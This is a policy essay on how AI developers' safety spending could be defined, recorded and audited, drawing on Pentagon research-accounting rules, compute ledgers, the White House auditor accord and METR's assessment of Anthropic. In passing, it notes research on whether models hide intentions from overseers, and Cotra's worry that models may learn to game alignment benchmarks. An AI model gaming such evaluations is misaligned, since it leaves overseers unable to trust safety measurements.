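Google's and Meta's audited annual accounts give total research and development spending but no separate figure for AI safety. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public in June 2026, and OpenAI may follow next year, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter. More listings will bring more audited totals. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have not published any figure for safety's share that is comparable even to Anthropic's one-week estimate.

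Staff numbers are no more reliable. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Meta had about 40,000 people working on "safety and security" and had spent more than $20 billion on it since 2016. Most of this was for work such as moderating posts and protecting accounts. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people. Both companies could truthfully call these people safety staff, but the two numbers cover such different work that comparing them would be meaningless. The best-known independent ranking, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grades companies using public documents and their answers to a questionnaire, so it can't provide audited headcounts or budgets either.

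### Proposals for a minimum share

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in their 2024 *Science* paper. In a separate 2023 statement, Bengio and other Western and Chinese scientists asked leading developers for the same minimum.

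One-third is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the two shares measure different things. The proposal covers whole research budgets, including salaries, and it counts work on ethical use. That breadth makes the target easier to reach and easier to game. A developer with a $10 billion research budget might spend $600 million on work that almost anyone would call safety research, and another $2.8 billion on testing products, filtering harmful requests and training models to follow instructions. If it counted all of this as safety spending, its share would be 34 percent, and it would meet the target without doing any new work.

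Newer proposals mostly concern compute, which is easier to meter than money. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, along with a monthly ceiling on risk. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up the compute. In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed.

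Taking compute from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays new capabilities. The delay gives safety researchers longer to learn but makes customers wait for better models. In Gan's baseline case, taking compute from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The best rule that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

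Gan's model addresses a common objection to any fixed minimum, that nobody knows in advance how much safety research is worth doing. In the model, committing to a constant share without knowing this has little downside, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. That exception could be large. Teaching an AI model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. The distinction that matters most in Gan's model, between safety work that also makes AI more capable and safety work that doesn't, is therefore one of the hardest to draw in practice.

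Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose publishing how compute is used so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log every job it runs on its chips, recording the GPU-hours (hours multiplied by the number of chips) and details such as the type of work and the user. It would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else and publish the totals. In their two examples, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research, while one that is slowing down uses 20 percent for that research and 51 percent for customers.

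They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. With more safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. That might be good enough to verify a fall from 66 to 20 percent, but it would be much less useful for a safety share as small as Anthropic's, because the error could be about as large as the share itself. Their main dividing line also groups safety research with serving customers, so a minimum for safety spending would need a second line to separate the two.

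A more basic limitation of a spending minimum is that it measures effort rather than results. One company could spend a third of its budget on safety research that finds nothing useful, while another makes an important advance with a small team. Supporters can reply that researchers without compute are unlikely to find anything, as the Superalignment team's experience suggests. A minimum would at least make it harder for managers to refuse every request for compute.

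### What the new AI laws ask for

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must publish basic information when they release one and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but none of these duties requires developers to disclose how much they spend on safety.

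The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely stated in its framework that it devotes a tenth of its compute to safety, the state could probably seek a penalty, but a company can avoid that risk by leaving the number out.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incidents. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like California, New York doesn't require developers to disclose their safety spending or to spend a minimum amount on safety.

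The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering resources. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. The code doesn't specify how much is appropriate or require companies to publish the amounts. The EU's AI Office can request documents from developers, so it could in principle ask a signatory how it decided what was appropriate. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

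### Why selling to the Pentagon doesn't open the books

Several of these companies sell to the Pentagon, but CAS 420, the standard that makes defense contractors record research by project, rarely applies to AI developers. A company becomes subject to it through particular kinds of contract, and the Pentagon mostly buys AI in other ways.

The widest exemption is for commercial products and services. If the Pentagon buys a chatbot subscription at a fixed price, the Cost Accounting Standards don't apply. The FAR's cost principles, which extend most of CAS 420 to smaller contractors, normally don't apply either, because the market sets the price and nobody needs to examine the seller's costs. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, a price from which an auditor would learn nothing about safety research.

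A second exemption covers other fixed-price contracts that the Pentagon awards through adequate competition without asking for certified cost data. The rationale is again that the government has less need to examine a company's accounts when the company bears the risk of its own costs and competitors hold the price down.

A third route around the rules is an *other transaction agreement*, a deal that Congress allows the Pentagon to make outside the normal procurement system, often for prototypes. The FAR and the Cost Accounting Standards don't automatically apply to these agreements, but the two sides can include similar terms.

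The Pentagon used this route for some of its best-known AI awards. In June 2025 it announced a fixed-amount prototype agreement of this type with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, and committed about $2 million at the start. In July its AI office announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. The July announcement referred only to contract awards, but Google's and xAI's were probably the same type as Anthropic's, because the same office made them for the same purpose.

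The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act narrowed the standards further by raising their thresholds to $35 million for any coverage and $100 million for full coverage. For the 2025 awards, though, the type of agreement mattered more than the threshold. A cost-type contract worth $200 million would have been large enough for full coverage:

| How the Pentagon buys | Does the developer have to record its research by project? |
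|---|---|
| A commercial subscription at a fixed price | No |
| A fixed-amount prototype under an other transaction agreement | No, unless the agreement requires it |
| A $50 million cost-type contract, with no other covered work | Yes, through the FAR, unless the company is exempt as a nontraditional contractor |
| A $200 million cost-type contract | Yes, under CAS 420 itself |

Companies that have the exemption in the third row tend to keep it. Under federal law, a company generally counts as a nontraditional contractor if it has gone at least a year without a fully covered Pentagon contract. Nontraditional contractors get easier access to prototype agreements, which don't count toward coverage. The same defense act also exempts these contractors from the FAR's cost principles. An AI developer can therefore sell to the Pentagon for years without needing the accounting system that a shipyard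 must have.

There are good reasons for this. The Pentagon wants technology from companies that earn most of their money elsewhere, and many of them would rather give up the sale than rebuild their accounting systems. The government also has much less to lose than the Navy did at Newport News Shipbuilding, where it paid for nearly all the yard's research. A $200 million agreement spread evenly over two years comes to $50 million per half-year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

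That small share would limit the effect of CAS 420 even if it did apply. If the Pentagon paid 0.3 percent of a developer's research costs, refusing to reimburse a badly documented $10 million project would cost the company about $30,000. Few companies would reorganize their research records to avoid that loss. SpaceX is a partial exception because it sells the Pentagon far more, in launches and satellite services, but largely at fixed prices.

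### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have nevertheless promised the White House that by December 31, 2026, each will set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The promise adds dates to a two-page accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees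 everyone and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't list spending among the auditor's subjects, and the commitments the White House published in December don't include it either. The auditor's job is to find out whether controls work, which in some ways is a better question than what they cost. An auditor might well discover that a monitoring team is too small to do its job and tell the board. But the accord doesn't require anyone to add up the company's safety spending or check a public claim about it. Long-term research like the Superalignment team's could fall outside the audit completely, because it isn't a control on any current model.

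The companies also have a good deal of freedom in how they carry this out. They must announce a timetable for their technical controls by December 31, and they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor hired on December 31 would therefore start a month before the standards are due. For the board committees, the companies only "aim" to meet the January date. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

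## Testing the defense model on AI safety spending

Nobody seems to have proposed adapting the Pentagon's rules for contractors' research to AI safety spending. The closest proposal deals with compute instead of money. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen's plan is a detailed version of the same idea. It leaves out salaries but includes a ledger, a rule for sorting work, an auditor and a penalty. Dean and Larsen say they published it quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

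### One budget, three safety shares

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, close to You's estimate of Anthropic's compute bill for a single quarter. It spends $200 million on projects solely for safety, such as finding ways to detect deception by a model, and $1.5 billion on training that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as teaching it to follow instructions accurately. The other $8.3 billion goes to making models more capable.

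| What counts as safety spending | Amount | Share of research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only projects | $200 million | 2% |
| Safety-only projects and half of the mixed training | $950 million | 9.5% |
| Safety-only projects and all of the mixed training | $1.7 billion | 17% |

All three figures could come from the same accurate accounts. If an auditor found that engineers who charged $30 million to the safety-only projects were working on a coding product, the shares would fall to 1.7, 9.2 and 16.7 percent. That would be a serious finding, since it would remove 15 percent of the safety-only money. But it would lower each share by only 0.3 points, while changing the definition can move the share by 15 points.

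An auditor could therefore be very useful in some disputes about the figure and nearly useless in others:

| Disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the company really spend the $200 million? | Payroll records, invoices and computing logs |
| Did a product team's jobs run on the safety team's chips? | Computing logs and the code that ran |
| Does the $10 billion leave out some research? | Audited accounts and contracts with cloud companies |
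| Was a project only for safety? | Documents from when managers approved it, plus some judgment |
| How much of the mixed training counts? | The definition |
| Would the company have done the work anyway? | Probably nothing in the company's records |

There is no more evidence for counting half of the mixed training as safety spending than for counting a tenth. An accountant might prefer to count only the added cost. If the training would have cost $1.35 billion without its safety parts, those parts cost $150 million and the developer's safety share is 3.5 percent. This method works well when the safety part is a separate computing job, as OpenAI's monitoring presumably is, but badly when a single training run does both things, because the company itself would have to estimate the cost of a version nobody ran.

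Dean and Larsen avoid the problem by counting work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The invented developer would then report a safety share of 2 percent. This suits their aim of stopping companies from hiding capability research under another name. But if the same rule were used to enforce a 5 percent minimum, the developer would need another $300 million of safety-only projects and would get no credit for making its main training run safer, even if that did more good. Its researchers would also have a reason not to mention that their safety work had improved the product.

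Reporting the categories separately would probably be better. The developer would publish 2 percent for safety-only projects, 15 percent for mixed training and 83 percent for everything else. People who disagree about what counts as safety spending could then add up the categories they accept.

### Defining work by its purpose

Whether work counts as IR&D depends largely on who asked for it, so an auditor can at least read the contract and check its date. Safety work is harder to audit because its classification depends on why the company did it, and a company can have several reasons at once.

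Auditors also have trouble checking the defense rules that depend on purpose, such as the chief executive's determination. A definition of AI safety work should therefore rely as far as possible on what an outsider can observe, such as what a team tested and built.

A list of qualifying activities would help only if it were narrow. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a tax proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists eight qualifying areas. They include alignment and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, governance, and research on how people and AI systems can work together. A developer could plausibly claim the cost of designing a better chat window as research on how people and AI work together.

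The Pentagon and its contractors usually settled disputes over product lines by defining the product lines very broadly. An AI developer and a regulator worn down by such disputes could easily define "safety" just as broadly.

A more useful list would give examples of work that counts as safety-only and work that doesn't. It might include experiments on whether a model hides its intentions from its overseers, and exclude tests of whether a product works as advertised. Testing before release and monitoring afterward could have their own line, since companies do much of that work to sell the product. Anything not listed would count as mixed work until someone ruled on it. Companies would still argue about particular projects, but no single argument could move much money into the safety-only line.

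### The ledger and its shared costs

The equivalent of CAS 420 would be a ledger that records the staff time, compute and overhead of each research project. Large developers could probably keep one without adding many new systems. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that many large companies already log their compute by project, and that the big cloud providers give customers tools to do this.

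Anthropic has also shown that a developer can reconstruct much of its work after the fact. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026. It organized them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and its model Claude assessed how much of each kind of work AI was doing. The exercise measured automation, and an auditor of safety spending wouldn't want the company's own model to sort the tasks unchecked. But the same records could help show which projects people actually worked on.

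Dean and Larsen's proposed log would include the code and data behind each research job and identify any AI agent that started it. This would become more important as agents do more of the research, because timesheets don't record agents' work.

Compute is a shared cost. Anthropic moves its compute among research, model development, customers and internal use, and calls it "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes. A company keeping a ledger would have to divide the cost of such a pool among projects, much as a contractor divides its overhead.

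Suppose that $6 billion of the invented developer's research budget is compute, and the other $4 billion is pay and everything else. The safety-only projects use 1.5 percent of the compute and $110 million of the rest. In millions of dollars:

$$(0.015 \times 6{,}000) + 110 = 200$$

Safety-only work then gets 1.5 percent of the compute, 2.75 percent of the other spending and 2 percent of the total. IT之家 reported that Anthropic similarly said of its own 6 percent that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute doesn't directly show the company's overall effort. If developers could choose which percentage to publish, each would pick the one that looked best, so the rules should require them to publish all of them.

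Idle chips could badly distort the figures. In an example from Dean and Larsen, 7 percent of a company's compute is idle because of spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. For the invented developer, that would be $420 million. If the developer spread this cost over all its projects, the shares would hardly change. If it reserved the idle chips for its safety team on paper, safety-only spending would rise from $200 million to $620 million, or 6.2 percent of the budget, even if the team ran no new experiments.

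A simple remedy, based on CAS 420, is to charge safety projects exactly as the company charges other research in like circumstances. The same rule would stop a developer from charging the safety team's recruiters to safety while leaving every other team's recruiters in general overhead. The ledger would also have to convert hours on different chips to a common unit, as Dean and Larsen propose. Otherwise, an hour on an old chip would count as much as an hour on a new one.

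*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that companies and regulators still haven't agreed on which activities to count or how to report them. The only public guidelines it found came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major technology companies. The paper's first principle is to count all of a project's costs and compute. That would make each project's cost figures more reliable, but it wouldn't determine which projects are for safety.

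### A confidential register

A version of the Pentagon's project database for AI safety could hold a short description of each project, the reason it counts as safety, and its cost for the year. The cost should come straight from the ledger, to avoid entries like the $1 ones in the Pentagon's database.

The public could still see a sample. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random so that a project with twice the compute has twice the chance of selection. Suppose a tenth of the compute in that category really belongs to capability research. If each draw is independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions comes from a mislabeled project is

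$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

The result is the same whether the company hid one large project or a hundred small ones, because the draw is weighted by compute. If only 1 percent of the compute were mislabeled, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. Someone would also have to recognize the mislabeled project from a description the company wrote, so the auditor should be able to open the ledger, code and results behind each description.

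### What METR could see and publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has recently tried a role close to the auditor's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It also set a standard for independence, under which an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

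Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on training compute, headcount, benchmarks and the use of AI. An auditor of safety spending would need much of the same data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free AI usage for the work.

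METR found it much harder to publish the evidence than to see it. Under the terms set out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and say whether its findings depended heavily on that information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and could speed up other AI developers.

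Anthropic's reason is fairly good, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but outsiders still have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Pentagon audits are mostly confidential too, but a contracting officer can read the audit and refuse to pay. METR has no equivalent official to act on its findings. An AI auditor could keep most of its evidence confidential and still be effective if a regulator could read all of it and act on it.

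An audit of spending would probably need fewer redactions than METR's assessment. The audit's main result would be a few percentages, which depend less on interpretation than an estimate of how fast research is speeding up. Anthropic describes compute information as commercially sensitive but still published its 6 percent figure. A developer might object more strongly to publishing the cost of each project, since rivals could learn which ideas it was investing in.

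Who pays for the auditor is a further problem. The Pentagon's auditors work with public money, but *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that another METR investigation, into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, ran on credits that OpenAI paid for, at a cost of $400,000 according to the headline. Free credits don't prove bias, but an auditor that can't afford to work without the company's help isn't fully independent by Anthropic's own standard.

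### A cost for misreporting

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They think the threat of penalties would encourage honest checking inside the company, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

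They also concede that executives could still lie, and that staff could mislead them. A company could also distort the figures without anyone lying, if each team counted borderline work as safety work.

Honest optimism of that kind is hard to punish when the definition is vague, as the Newport News tanker case suggested. A sensible law would therefore reserve its firmest penalties for failures an auditor can check, such as a missing ledger or a project that ran without an entry. If a classification was disputed, the company would only have to correct the published figure, unless there was evidence of bad faith. An AI law should copy the Pentagon's firm deadline for database entries but also penalize wrong amounts.

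### Where AI developers differ from defense contractors

The defense system works largely because contractors want the Pentagon to reimburse their research costs. A contractor that leaves a project out of its claim loses money, so it has a strong incentive to report the cost and keep the receipts. The auditor mainly has to remove costs that don't qualify.

An AI developer's incentives are more mixed. If it wants a high safety share, it will readily list its safety projects, and an auditor can inspect each one, since the $200 million of safety-only work in the example might be only a few dozen projects. But the developer also gains by leaving capability research out of the total. Omitting $2 billion of it would raise the safety-only share from 2 to 2.5 percent and the broadest share from 17 to about 21 percent. Lifland makes this a separate task for the auditor, who must check both that the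 visible compute matches the report and that the company isn't using hidden compute.

Audited financial accounts would help reveal hidden spending, since a company can't easily omit billions of dollars from them. Gan finds that, in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Accounts like these can give a rough upper limit on research compute, but they can't separate safety work from the rest.

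The two cases also differ in who loses when the figure is too high. A contractor that inflates its IR&D takes money from the Pentagon, which therefore pays thousands of auditors to look for errors. A developer that relabels its mixed training as safety might impress customers or meet a quota, but nobody is charged for the overstated amount. The public may be badly misled, yet no single victim has enough at stake to fund an audit. A regulator would need its own budget and a legal reason to check.

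Neither system measures the quality of the research, but the Pentagon can test a resulting product, such as a radar, before deciding whether to buy it. AI safety has no comparable test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to game them.

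### Objections to the idea

Relabeling is the most obvious danger, and the best remedy is to make companies apply any new definition to earlier years as well. Suppose the developer reclassifies $300 million of existing work from mixed training to safety-only projects, raising its safety-only share from 2 to 5 percent. If it did the same work last year and has to restate that year's figure under the new definition, that figure also becomes 5 percent and the apparent growth disappears. Restatement wouldn't catch a developer that used a generous definition from the start, so the auditor would still have to compare companies.

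Trade secrets are a harder problem. Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law would let companies redact trade secrets and confidential business information if they briefly identified each redaction. That seems reasonable for a public report. Extending this allowance to the regulator would be a mistake, because a company could then defeat the audit by withholding records from everyone who might act on them.

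The audits would probably cost little compared with these companies' budgets. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's audit agency spent about nine cents for every $100 of contract costs it examined. At that rate, auditing a $10 billion research budget would cost about $9 million. The true figure might be several times higher, since auditors would need scarce technical skills and the developer would have to answer their questions. Even $50 million would be half of 1 percent of the budget. Smaller developers would find audits harder to afford, so a rule should probably exempt them.

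Rewarding companies for spending can also encourage waste. Under a 5 percent quota, the hypothetical developer might run $300 million of pointless experiments late in the year to avoid a penalty. A reporting requirement would tempt companies much less because it sets no target. Some might still waste money to look responsible, but unlike reimbursed defense contractors, they would bear the whole cost themselves.

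Cotra accepts that outside groups can usefully verify safety claims, but worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them, because companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could prove or disprove. An audit of spending partly avoids this problem, since an auditor can check a payroll without understanding deception in AI models. But how much a company spent on safety is an easier question than how safe its models are, and the audit could do harm if it led people to treat the spending figure as a measure of safety.

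A rule written now could also preserve today's ideas about which research matters. The wording that excludes contract work from IR&D has hardly changed since 1971, which is a bad precedent for a field whose methods change every few months. ARI proposes that its tax credit expire after ten years to force a review, but that is far too long. Revising the list of qualifying research every year would be safer. Companies could report under both the old and new lists for one year, so that a change in the definition wouldn't look like a change in spending.

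### Contracts, tax credits and legal duties

The government could use its purchases as leverage. A reimbursement rule would be very weak, since the Pentagon accounts for so little of a typical AI developer's revenue. Requiring a safety ledger as a condition of sale could do more, because a developer that refused to keep one would risk losing the whole of a $200 million agreement. But a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could decline, and the Pentagon would then lose a supplier it wanted. Congress would also have to reverse course, since it has lately been removing accounting requirements for new defense suppliers.

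A tax credit would offer more money. ARI proposes a credit of 25 percent for qualifying research, available only if the company spends more than it did the year before. Its two-page memo doesn't make clear whether the credit would cover all the qualifying spending or only the increase, and the difference is very large:

| Qualifying spending, last year and this year | Credit on all of it | Credit on the increase |
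|---|---|---|
| $200 million, then $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| $200 million, then $201 million | $50.25 million | $0.25 million |
| $200 million, then $260 million | $65 million | $15 million |
| $1.7 billion, then $2 billion, with mixed training included | $500 million | $75 million |

If the credit covered all of a company's safety spending, an extra $1 million of research could bring in $50 million, and companies would increase their safety budgets slightly each year. Crediting only the increase would be cheaper and fairer, but companies would still have a strong reason to relabel existing work as safety research.

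One advantage of a tax credit is that the tax agency already has auditors and penalties. ARI would also require companies to publish their findings, with exceptions for security, and to keep a public policy on how they manage risk. But tax returns are confidential, so the public might never see how much spending a company claimed. A developer that loses money and owes no tax might also get nothing for years unless the government paid the credit in cash.

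A legal duty to report safety spending seems the most promising option. It would apply to every large developer, regardless of its government sales or tax bill, and it wouldn't give companies a financial reason to report a higher figure. They might still overstate their spending to look good, so an auditor would need to check the reports.

California is the most likely place to try this, since it could build on SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state carries out that law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. According to Stan, California has also passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Checking a cost ledger could be a manageable early job for them, much narrower than the third-party assessment of companies' overall safety and security practices described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

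### What to publish

A reporting law would also have to settle how much the public sees. For the invented developer, the main possibilities look like this:

| Design | What the public sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public total | "$1.7 billion on safety" | The company can choose a broad definition, and the total grows with its budget |
| Confidential project records | Nothing, or a regulator's statement that the records are in order | Outsiders have to trust the regulator |
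| Audited ratios | 2% safety-only, 15% mixed, 83% other | A ratio hides the size of the effort and which projects the money paid for |

A public total is the easiest to produce but the least useful. Confidential records contain far more information, though the Pentagon's experience suggests that officials may hardly read them unless reviewing them is part of their job. Audited ratios are easier to compare if every company uses the same categories, but they don't show how much each company spends. Two percent is $200 million at the hypothetical developer and $20 million at one a tenth its size.

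The ratios and the confidential records would work best together. The auditor could sign the public ratios, and the regulator could keep the project records that support them. If the safety-only share jumped from 2 to 5 percent the following year, the public would see the jump, the restated earlier figure and the auditor's explanation. The regulator could then check the project records to see which projects had been reclassified.
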